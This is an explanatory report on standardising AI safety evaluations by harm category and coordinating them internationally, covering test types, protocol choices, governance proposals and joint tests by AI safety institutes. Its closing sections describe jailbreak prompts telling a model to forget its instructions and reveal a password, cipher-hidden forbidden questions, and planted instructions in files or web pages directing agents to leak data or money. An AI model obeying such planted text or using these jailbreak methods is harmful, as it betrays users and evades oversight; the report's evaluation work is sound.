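# Standardising AI evaluations by category of harm, and coordinating them internationally

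## What a standard for AI evaluations would have to fix

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and governments, universities and private testing firms run their own. Companies and governments partly rely on these tests for highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

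AI testers do not yet have settled methods, and the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Many governments and researchers therefore want policy bodies to decide on the tests for each harm category. Policy bodies are public or intergovernmental organisations with a mandate to set rules, standards or official guidance on AI. A harm category is a type of damage that evaluators test for separately, such as cyberattack, biological weapons, manipulation or privacy loss. Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

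### The main types of evaluation

The most familiar type of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring answers. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to an in-class exam. Two laboratories can run the same benchmark cheaply and often, which makes it the natural first candidate for a standard. But once many models score near the top of a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish them.

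In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, and they change their approach as they learn how it responds. This turns up faults that a fixed list of questions would miss, but it makes the results harder to repeat. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's findings can depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team exercises also tend to end when harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

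Uplift studies supply that baseline. These experiments measure how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task compared with the tools they had before. In the strongest version, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these trials from red teaming, which cannot estimate a system's effect on human performance because it does not randomise human participants.

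Agent tests give a model tools, such as a command line, and a long task to carry out by itself. Propensity evaluations measure how often a model behaves in a certain way, rather than whether it can. The types overlap a good deal. For example, an agent test can be a benchmark if its tasks and scoring are fixed. Developers also often say "evals" when they mean only benchmarks.

### Why different harms need different tests

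Cyberattacks are well suited to automatic testing, because a program can check whether an agent broke into a machine. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is one of about a dozen AI safety institutes, meaning government bodies that test advanced AI models, whatever their official names. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated networks, one for a 32-step attack on a company and the other for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. An agent has to combine different skills over a long sequence of steps, much as a human intruder would. Although the networks are simulated, the test measures something close to the attacks that people fear.

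The distance between the test and the real event is much greater for biological weapons. No one can ethically run the real event, so testers use stand-ins, and the choice of stand-in matters a lot. Leading models had already beaten experts on written benchmarks of laboratory knowledge when Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the study reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices who had the internet and the best language models of the day (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

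This is weaker evidence of "no uplift" than it looks, because so few people finished in either group. A later pooled analysis by the same researchers put the likely effect on a typical task at 1.4 times the success rate, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a small hindrance or a doubling. The models are also well over a year old. The result still matters for method, because a high score on written questions did not carry over into anything like the same advantage in the lab. Specialists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning how far a test measures what it is meant to measure.

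Tests for manipulation need human participants for a different reason. Manipulation succeeds only if somebody changes their mind or behaviour, and a fixed set of questions can't measure that. For the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their belief on a question of public policy, finance or health, then either talked with a model that had a covert goal or read slanted information cards. Afterwards, they rated the belief again and made small commitments with real stakes. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations and gave it only the goal in others.

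How often the model used such tactics did not reliably predict how often it succeeded. A test that measures the use of these tactics could therefore rank the same models differently from a test that measures their success. The results also differed between countries, so results from one country may not apply in another.

Whether a disclosure counts as a privacy loss depends on who is entitled to see the information. An agent that handles someone's e-mail may need their home address for one task and leak it during the next, so a test has to specify the data, the task and the people allowed to receive the data. Korea and Singapore have jointly tested agents for this kind of data leakage, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site.

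How often a harm occurs also limits which tests can detect it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred. A benchmark of 1,000 independent prompts will almost certainly reveal this, since the chance of seeing no dangerous answers is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. If the rate is one in a million, the same benchmark will find nothing 99.9% of the time, so that result is nearly worthless as evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out this boundary formally and checks eight evaluation suites against it. They were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A benchmark of modest size may therefore be enough to test for everyday privacy leaks, but it would give false assurance about a one-in-a-million route to a weapon.

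### Six layers of agreement

Two policy bodies that agree models need testing may agree on little else. They might reach agreement at any of six layers: the list of harms, the risk model, the type of test, the protocol, the threshold and the form of the report.

AI companies' published safety frameworks, which set out how each firm plans to manage severe risks, differ even in which harms they list. Most cover CBRN hazards (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattack and some form of autonomous behaviour. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Google and NVIDIA also listed manipulation, NVIDIA added unlawful discrimination at scale, and OpenAI's three tracked categories included neither. Public lists also change over time. For example, Bengio and colleagues covered privacy in the 2025 edition of their report but left it out of the 2026 edition, which they narrowed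 to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

A risk model is an explicit account of the steps by which a measured ability could lead to real damage. For biological weapons, it might describe a novice working alone with a chatbot, or a trained team that needs help with one difficult step. Hong and colleagues tested something like the first case, and their result has little bearing on the second. Bodies that share the category "biological weapons" but use different risk models will recruit different participants, set different tasks and measure different things.

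A standard would also have to specify the type of test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists automated assessments, expert red teaming and human uplift trials as the three main methods in use for CBRN and cyber misuse. A rule that says only "evaluate for biological risk" allows any of them. Agreeing on the type may not be enough. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks for agents reach contradictory conclusions because they differ in which risks they cover and how they measure them.

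The protocol is the full set of procedures for running the test, including the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the time or computing budget, and the scoring. It also includes elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that the test shows what it can do, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers switched off, which makes sense for measuring what a model knows but not for measuring what the public can get out of it. The label "uplift study" does not specify a protocol. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, gave 57 novices questions and coding tasks on a computer, with no laboratory work.

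A threshold is a level of ability or expected harm at which stronger safeguards or other action are required. Companies define their thresholds in ways that are hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues note that companies' frameworks, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. A threshold based on scores is easy to check but may have little to do with danger, while one based on expected harm is directly related to danger but hard to check.

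The last layer is the form of the report, which determines whether an outsider can tell what the tester did at the other layers. Reporting so far has been poor. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review of model reports against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, in which no report fully met the criteria.

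### How the number of attempts can reverse a verdict

An example with invented numbers shows why the protocol matters so much. Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same cyber tasks, and the model has a 0.12 probability of solving each task on any one attempt, independently of earlier attempts. Both institutes use the same threshold, under which a model that solves 50% of the tasks needs stronger safeguards.

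The first institute allows one attempt per task, and the expected score is 12%. The second allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance that all ten fail is 0.88¹⁰, about 0.28, so the expected score is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

One institute clears the model and the other calls for stronger safeguards, though neither has made an arithmetic error. The verdict changes between five attempts (47%) and six (54%), and an engineer might choose the number without much thought. The scoring rule matters just as much. If the second institute had averaged its ten attempts instead of taking the best, its expected score would have been 12% again.

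An outsider cannot always convert one result into the other. Suppose instead that the model always solves 12 of every 100 tasks and never solves the rest. It would then score 12% whether it had one attempt or ten. The formula above holds only because the example makes every task equally hard and every attempt independent, which is not true of real benchmarks. A reader would need results for each task to translate between protocols, which is a reason to standardise the form of the report along with the protocol.

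Which institute has the better protocol depends on the risk model. The ten-attempt test better models an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, while the single-attempt test better models one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

Measurements on real models show effects of a similar size. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI varied the budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and measured the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks in the institute's suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

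*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which comes mostly from the same institute, found that letting a model submit repeated answers raised scores on benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The benefit of a bigger token budget varied between benchmarks, which rules out a simple correction factor. It also suggests that a standard should have evaluators report a curve of scores against budget, as the paper recommends, because a single fixed budget increasingly understates what newer models can do.

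### Who sets standards, and with what force

Four kinds of body try to settle these matters. Regulators write and enforce rules under a law. AI safety institutes develop and run tests, often by agreement with the developer. Formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), draft technical texts through committees. Intergovernmental bodies, such as the United Nations and the G7 group of rich democracies, try to get governments to agree on common principles. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a commentary from the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, lists efforts by the European Union, the United States and the UN, along with a Japanese-led G7 project, and calls the result a cacophony.

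These bodies' outputs differ in how binding they are. Guidance describes good practice, and a tester may ignore it. The NIST draft of January 2026 is guidance. *Best Practice*, the 2026 document on automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is also guidance, and ten AI safety institutes share it. A voluntary standard states requirements precisely enough for someone to check whether a firm has met them. The firm chooses whether to adopt it, though a customer may insist. NIST has published an outline for a formal, voluntary standard on AI testing. A legal duty binds the firm whether it agrees or not, and a regulator can penalise a breach.

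The three can be combined. A law may impose a broad duty to evaluate and leave the method to a voluntary text, as the EU does with its AI Act and the code of practice that helps companies comply with it. Judging a regime by its most binding part can therefore mislead, because a binding duty that leaves the protocol open may do less to make evaluations comparable than a voluntary standard that specifies the protocol.

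Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts test results produced in another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) proposed a step towards this, in which the EU's AI Office and UK AISI would align their methods for setting and measuring thresholds so that each could recognise the other's measurements of risk. Recognising a measurement requires less trust than recognising a verdict. In the invented example, either institute could accept the other's task-by-task records and still apply its own rule on attempts and its own threshold. To accept a "pass" without those records, it would have to trust every choice the other institute made in reaching it.

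Advocates expect three main benefits. First, results would become comparable, so a score from Seoul could inform a decision in Brussels. Second, developers and institutes would repeat fewer tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that common evaluations would cut companies' costs across borders even if one country made them compulsory and another left them voluntary, though it doesn't estimate the saving. Third, developers would have less to gain from lax testing. A developer that tests thoroughly bears the expense and may find something that delays its release, while a rival with a laxer test avoids both. Common tests would remove that advantage only if every serious competitor had to use them in every country it might move to. Bengio and colleagues describe regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to avoid stricter rules, but they also warn that international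 coordination requires countries to give up some sovereignty and room to experiment.

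## Proposals for a body that would set evaluation standards

Under a system run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a laboratory in one country can test a new pesticide, and governments in dozens of others must accept the data. AI evaluators lack this form of mutual recognition. The OECD system is a good point of comparison for proposals on AI, because its members had to decide who chooses the test for each harm and who checks the testers.

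### The precedent in chemical safety

OECD members began in 1971 by addressing individual substances such as mercury. By the mid-1970s thousands of new chemical products were entering the market every year, too many to handle one at a time, so the members started writing common test methods. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes the resulting binding decision of 1981 on the "Mutual Acceptance of Data". Every member must accept safety data from any other member if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its rules of Good Laboratory Practice.

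The Test Guidelines are sorted by what they measure. According to an OECD brochure of December 2024, they include more than 160 methods, about half of them for effects on human health, such as eye irritation, skin allergy and genetic damage. Before a method becomes a guideline, its developers must show that other laboratories can reproduce the results on coded samples. With help from a network of more than 1,500 experts, government representatives from each country then review the draft and try to reach consensus, so they decide which test suits which type of harm.

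National authorities check that laboratories follow Good Laboratory Practice, and inspectors from other countries visit each national authority every ten years to evaluate its work. Seven countries outside the OECD have joined the system in full, including India, Brazil and South Africa but not China.

Governments share only the data. Each one still decides whether a chemical is safe enough to sell, and under what conditions. Likewise, the two AI institutes in the earlier example could exchange task-by-task records without accepting each other's verdicts.

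The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's whole chemicals programme saves more than EUR 309 million a year, after costs of roughly EUR 8 million. Around two thirds of the savings come from companies no longer having to repeat pesticide tests, which cost about EUR 21.5 million for each new active ingredient. The estimate is less certain than it appears, because it relies on surveys of industry, from which the OECD inferred that a second country would otherwise reject 35% of the data on a new pesticide.

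Much of this could carry over to AI, because developers sell the same model in many countries and governments want to check it for many of the same harms. Governments could share methods and inspect each other's testers while keeping their own thresholds. Some newer OECD guidelines also set performance targets on a list of reference chemicals instead of prescribing a single test, and any sufficiently similar method that meets the targets is acceptable. An AI standard could likewise specify what a cyber test must be able to detect and let each institute write its own tasks. Instead of reference chemicals, it would need reference models whose abilities testers had agreed on in advance.

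AI evaluations differ from chemical tests in other ways. Publishing a test does not change the chemical, but a developer can train an AI model on published questions, even by accident. An AI body would therefore have to keep many of its test items secret, whereas the OECD expects the formulas and software in its methods to be public once a guideline is out. An AI standard would also have to specify the tools, prompts and computing budget for two laboratories to be testing the same thing.

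Speed is perhaps the biggest difference. The OECD's part of the work on a guideline typically takes one and a half to three years, and in that time an AI developer may replace its best model more than once. Developing and validating the method beforehand can cost several hundred thousand euros. The collection is still growing after four decades, and Bergeson and Hutton, in a law firm's note, report two new guidelines for nanomaterials in July 2026.

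The economic argument is also weaker for AI. The savings in chemicals come from the large number of products that need expensive tests, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Lower compliance costs probably couldn't justify a new institution by themselves, so the case for one has to rest mainly on safety.

### A consortium of evaluators

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) made one of the earliest detailed proposals in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They used "societal-scale risks" to mean damage to whole nations or to large systems such as supply chains and financial markets. In September 2023 they could list only six outside organisations that tested frontier models for such risks. They thought the RAND Corporation had a strong record of objective research, but that the other five had close ties to the companies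 whose models they tested.

Proponents of a standards body feared that adding evaluators would not be enough without coordination. If a law requires developers to get approval from an accredited evaluator but lets them choose which one, lenient evaluators will win customers because they cause less trouble and issue the same certificate as strict ones. Countries can also compete for AI companies by being lenient. Evaluators might also choose the same popular topics, with half of them studying deception and none studying concentration of power. They had no shared definitions or reporting rules, and no regular way to warn one another about a dangerous ability.

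The consortium would aim to act as an intermediary between developers, evaluators and governments, set standards quickly, and advise regulators, partly by certifying evaluators. Developers could be members, but the paper suggests that anyone with a conflict of interest might have no say in decisions or standards.

The division of labour is the most original part of the plan. A developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model. The consortium would classify the model as "frontier" or "fringe" (advanced but no longer at the forefront), mainly by the computing power used to train it. Both would face stringent tests. Frontier systems would also undergo continuous red teaming during training, because nobody could list all their dangerous abilities in advance.

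The consortium, rather than the developer, would then assign the evaluators. Each evaluator would hold certificates for particular types of risk, such as biological or cyber risks, and would write a report recommending approval or rejection. The consortium would issue only a few certificates for each risk to make evaluators compete on the quality of their methods. It could also fix the price of each type of evaluation so that unpopular risks still attracted specialists, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this might need an exemption from US antitrust law. If an evaluator found a new dangerous ability, the consortium would alert the other developers and evaluators, coordinate a response such as a joint pause, and revise its standards.

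Expert panels without conflicts of interest would decide who was competent to test for each harm, and members would agree the initial standards by consensus. The paper doesn't itself match tests to harms. Its plan has six steps: collect feedback, study similar organisations, hold a workshop, assemble a new team to write a detailed plan, raise money for it and form the consortium.

The paper warns that the consortium might turn into a lobby for its members or set standards that nobody enforces, and that other countries might ignore it if it seemed to be a Western project. The paper also contrasts the consortium with a company that certifies organic food. If one country lets in falsely labelled vegetables, its neighbours can still keep them out, but an unsafe AI system in one country can do damage in others. A consortium for AI therefore needs far wider participation than a food label does.

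Governments have since taken over much of the consortium's intended role. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. The US government's testing centre has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A government tester does not depend on developers' fees, which removes one cause of the race to the bottom. But a developer can decline a voluntary test, which it could not do under a consortium backed by law.

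Apollo Research (2024), one of the six evaluators listed in the consortium paper, proposed a lighter arrangement to the United Nations in March 2024, under which national testing bodies would still choose their own tests. A UN AI Observatory would give these bodies a protected channel for sharing findings, hold a yearly conference on the science of evaluations and track incidents. Apollo thought it unlikely that every country would have sufficiently robust testing within five years, so it wanted the observatory to pass findings on to countries that lacked it. The International Network, which AI safety institutes founded eight months later, provides a similar channel, but most countries are not among its ten members.

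### A taskforce inside the European Union

A standard-setter has more influence if it works alongside a regulator. For this reason, the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, November 2024) proposes a body in the European Union, which was then the only jurisdiction that could compel companies to evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Its four criteria for evaluations are also useful well beyond Europe.

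Internal validity is the extent to which a result is true within the test itself, rather than caused by a flaw in the method. A benchmark lacks internal validity if rewording the questions changes the scores a lot. Scores can also change by chance. One researcher cited in the paper ran a set of hard science questions ten times, with the model writing out its reasoning each time, and got noticeably different results. Standards could require adequate sample sizes, statistical tests, a random order of questions and evidence that the model had not seen the questions in training.

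A test can be sound in this sense and still lack external validity, which is the extent to which its results hold outside the test. External validity includes construct validity. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3, a model that anyone can download. Meta tested how often it complied with harmful requests, but users can cheaply remove the safeguards by further training. A low rate of compliance in Meta's test is therefore poor evidence about what a determined user could get from the model. Remedies include defining the risk clearly, consulting experts on the harm in question, and using strong elicitation.

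Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the evaluation with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. For a coding benchmark, a second team would need the questions, the scoring program, the software versions and the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. Trials with human participants are much harder to repeat, and the paper allows some evaluations to be less reproducible if the evaluators can justify it.

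An evaluation is portable if different organisations can run it on their own equipment without rebuilding it. A test is reproducible but not portable if it gives its creators the same result every time but depends on software that works only in their laboratory. The UK institute's Inspect, a software package for running and scoring tests, is a step towards portability. Portability matters in practice in the EU because the AI Act allows for evaluations by the developer, by the EU's AI Office and by independent experts whom the office appoints.

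The criteria can conflict. A multiple-choice virology test can be statistically sound and easy to repeat and share, yet have little external validity, as the gap between written scores and laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests. An eight-week laboratory trial is closer to the real danger but far harder to repeat or share. A standard that rewarded convenience would push evaluators towards the multiple-choice test, so a policy body would have to specify which criterion comes first for each harm.

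In this plan, the taskforce, a group of independent researchers, would choose the tests. It would help maintain a list of systemic risks and, for each one, describe experiments that would show the risk is present. No other proposal here so directly makes a body responsible for matching tests to harms. The taskforce would also publish updated standards, perhaps every twelve months, and identify cases where a standard would not improve safety. It would approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations by companies, the AI Office and third parties, before and after a model's release.

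The paper suggests that the taskforce could sit within either of two AI Act bodies. The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts would keep it separate from industry. The Advisory Forum would let industry experts take part and would link the taskforce to Europe's formal standards organisations, and through them to ISO.

Companies that build the models would have to commit to a good deal of openness. They would hand over scores on individual benchmarks, the model's actual answers, the elicitation methods, the tools available to the model and the number of staff hours spent on each evaluation. They would also give the taskforce several kinds of access:

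- the product as customers would use it, and versions without its safeguards
- the model's internal workings, and the ability to train it further
- related models, and separate components such as content filters
- the training data, or at least a description of it

Such access could expose trade secrets. The paper suggests that reviewers could work in secure rooms on the company's premises, or use a controlled connection that lets them study the model without copying it.

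Paskov and colleagues expect the taskforce to have trouble with recruitment, because it might not match industry salaries, and with procedures too slow for the technology. They also warn that extra paperwork might discourage new evaluators and new methods when both are scarce, and that official standards might convince people the risks were under control when nobody had shown that the standards worked. False reassurance seems the more serious danger, since a company could fully meet a weak standard and then point to its compliance.

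The paper proposed writing its list of company commitments into the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. The EU has since taken a different approach and now has rules in force for testing four systemic risks.

### Safety institutes as standard-setters

The AI safety institutes could also set the standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) argues that the institutes have their own technical staff, already work with one another, and can bring together companies and researchers in their own countries. Formal standards committees often lack technical staff. Their members are mostly general standards bodies that rely on outside advice, which gives companies an opening to shape the standards.

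Fort compares three groups of countries that could set standards together. Two build on the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a May 2024 statement on AI safety by ten countries and the EU. The third is the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Fort rates each group on how fast it could respond to change, how widely others would accept its standards and how much expertise it has.

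| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

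The ratings are Fort's own judgements, but the trade-off is plausible. ISO and the IEC usually revise a standard every five years, and their AI committee had 39 participating countries in August 2024. A smaller group could move faster but would face resistance from countries outside it, especially China. Fort argues that the institutes of the Seoul signatories should decide how to test for dangerous abilities, because the choice depends on how much risk a society will tolerate and these countries hold fairly similar views on that. The institutes could later submit their methods to ISO and the IEC. Most would need a wider mandate and more staff for this, including the British institute, which had no formal role in setting standards.

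The International Network is the closest existing equivalent to Fort's first group. Its members have agreed on guidance for automated tests, which falls well short of the common safety thresholds Fort had in mind.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* asks for no new body at all. Its disclaimer says that it does not necessarily reflect the OECD's official views. The roadmap would have evaluators:

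1. balance common tests with versions adapted to different languages, cultures and uses
2. test systems throughout their life, not only before release
3. train qualified examiners and find ways to explain results to the public while protecting company secrets
4. adapt tests to each organisation's role, since a company that builds a model and one that installs it in a product need different checks
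5. develop the tests through an open process that draws on safety institutes, standards organisations and reporting schemes already in place

The first step has some support. Several companies promised at India's AI Impact Summit in 2026 to improve their tests across languages and contexts. The manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show why that is worth doing, since their results differed between countries. But the roadmap does not specify who would choose between two rival tests for the same harm. In the OECD's own chemical system, national representatives have the authority to approve a method.

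### From national rules to international inspectors

The most ambitious plan is for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards for the safe and peaceful use of nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that countries follow them. Belfield (2024) proposes this agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper posted online in July 2025.

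Belfield begins with national law. Governments would first require companies to report any training run that uses more than about 10²⁶ calculations. Over time they would also ask for a risk assessment before training, audits of data centres and stronger protection against theft. Eventually a regulator could block a model's release until independent tests showed it was acceptably safe.

The international agency would then grow out of these national systems in five phases:

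1. AI safety institutes evaluate a new generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes build ways to share data and test together through the International Network.
3. Governments use the regular AI summits to agree on safeguards and on thresholds for severe risk.
4. Monitors check whether companies keep their promises, at first by comparing their published policies with independent findings.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

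Standards would appear early in this sequence and without a treaty. Belfield would call it a standard if the institutes agreed on the best steps for evaluating a given topic and each applied them in its own country. Technical staff at the institutes would therefore decide which test suits which harm, one topic at a time, while ministers dealt with thresholds.

Unlike the other proposals, this one includes a means of enforcement. Only countries that the agency found to be complying with its safeguards could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. This rule is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards.

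Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software, which anyone can copy, while uranium is a physical material. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and scarce chips, which are easy to detect. This is a good answer as long as dangerous abilities require computing on that scale. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the computing needed, or if training could be spread over many sites.

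The agency would also need sound tests for each harm before its inspections meant much. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, which bears directly on whether it can make a bomb. A count of chips shows how large a training run could have been, but not whether the resulting model can help a novice make a virus.

Membership is another weak point. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, given the rivalry between the US and China, China's objections to export controls on chips, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would leave some of the world's leading AI developers outside its safeguards.

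The first two phases have partly happened, since institutes now test frontier models and work together through the International Network. The inspectorate is still only a proposal, and a new call for an international institution came in autumn 2026. The nuclear precedent also developed slowly, as the IAEA dates from 1957 but its model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s.

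## The joint tests run by AI safety institutes

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the International Network ran three joint testing exercises, the closest governments have come to trying out a common evaluation protocol. The institutes were studying their own methods more than the models. In the two later rounds, they withheld which model got which score but reported in detail what went wrong.

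| | Pilot | Languages | Agents: leakage and fraud | Agents: cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leads | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan, with the UK leading a separate cyber strand | Singapore | UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two, unnamed | Two open models, unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | 10 | 9 | Not varied |
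| Harms | None in particular | Privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, jailbreaking | Leakage of sensitive information, fraud | Cyberattack |
| Size | Three benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks, ten attempts each |
| Scoring | Benchmark scores | One AI grader, human reviewers | Two AI graders, human reviewers | Automatic check for a hidden string of text |

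### The pilot and the pre-release tests of late 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot ahead of the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls it a proof of concept. The model was Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B. The three benchmarks dealt with academic knowledge, invented answers and ability in different languages, so the pilot did not match a test to any particular harm. The US institute ran the language benchmark and found the model much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

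At about the same time, the US and British institutes jointly tested two commercial models before their developers released them. They examined the biological and cyber abilities of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its ability to develop software and AI, and its safeguards, and published the results in November 2024. Their December report on OpenAI's o1 covered the same areas except safeguards. Both were frontier models then, so these tests were more relevant to a release decision than anything the Network has done since. But the two institutes ran separate tests and combined the findings, so they did not have to agree on one protocol.

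### One set of prompts in ten languages

The multilingual exercise did need a single protocol. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how the institutes put it together from three existing sets of English prompts:

- 400 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, with 100 each for privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime
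- 48 prompts on private and sensitive information from a Japanese set called AnswerCarefully
- 251 prompts from a Meta cybersecurity benchmark, which try to make a model break its instructions, for example by telling it to forget them and reveal a password

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, using a mix of machine translation and native speakers. For some languages, they translated only part of the set. Canada, for instance, translated 148 of the 699 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi. Singapore's institute then ran the tests in all ten languages. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Reviewers at the institutes checked the answers in their own languages and overruled the model when they disagreed with it.

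On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English, but the gap depended heavily on the type of harm. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japan's institute also ran the jailbreaking prompts itself. The attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Korea's institute examined 127 cases in which the answers differed between Korean and English. The attack had worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29.

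For privacy, the pattern was reversed. English answers were less acceptable than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other. Testing only in English would therefore have understated the danger from jailbreaks and overstated the danger to privacy. A standard that matches tests to harms may also need to choose the test languages for each harm.

Translation also changed what some prompts tested. One prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, "to copy", which is a far more innocent request. A prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was supposed to test respect for copyright, but Canada's reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired there, so helping was legal.

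The models often failed to answer in the language of the prompt. One replied in English to 62% of the Japanese AILuminate prompts. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin, so the Cantonese figures mostly measure responses in other languages.

A model could also be rated safe because it lacked the ability to answer. One French prompt used a simple cipher to hide a question meant to get a forbidden answer. The model decoded it wrongly, talked about something else and passed. Canada's reviewer for Telugu marked many answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. So a model that improves in Telugu could get a worse safety score with no change to its safeguards.

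### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

For the third exercise, the institutes gave models simulated tools and tasks to carry out with them. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send out private data or money. The rest were innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

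Most of the 156 tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The institutes translated the tasks into eight languages, along with about 1,000 tools. Translating tools was harder than translating questions, because a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the matching program.

The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from roughly 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from about 14% to 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger agent. These rates are much lower than those in the multilingual exercise, but they are weak evidence that agents are less safe than chatbots, because the models, tasks and harms were all different.

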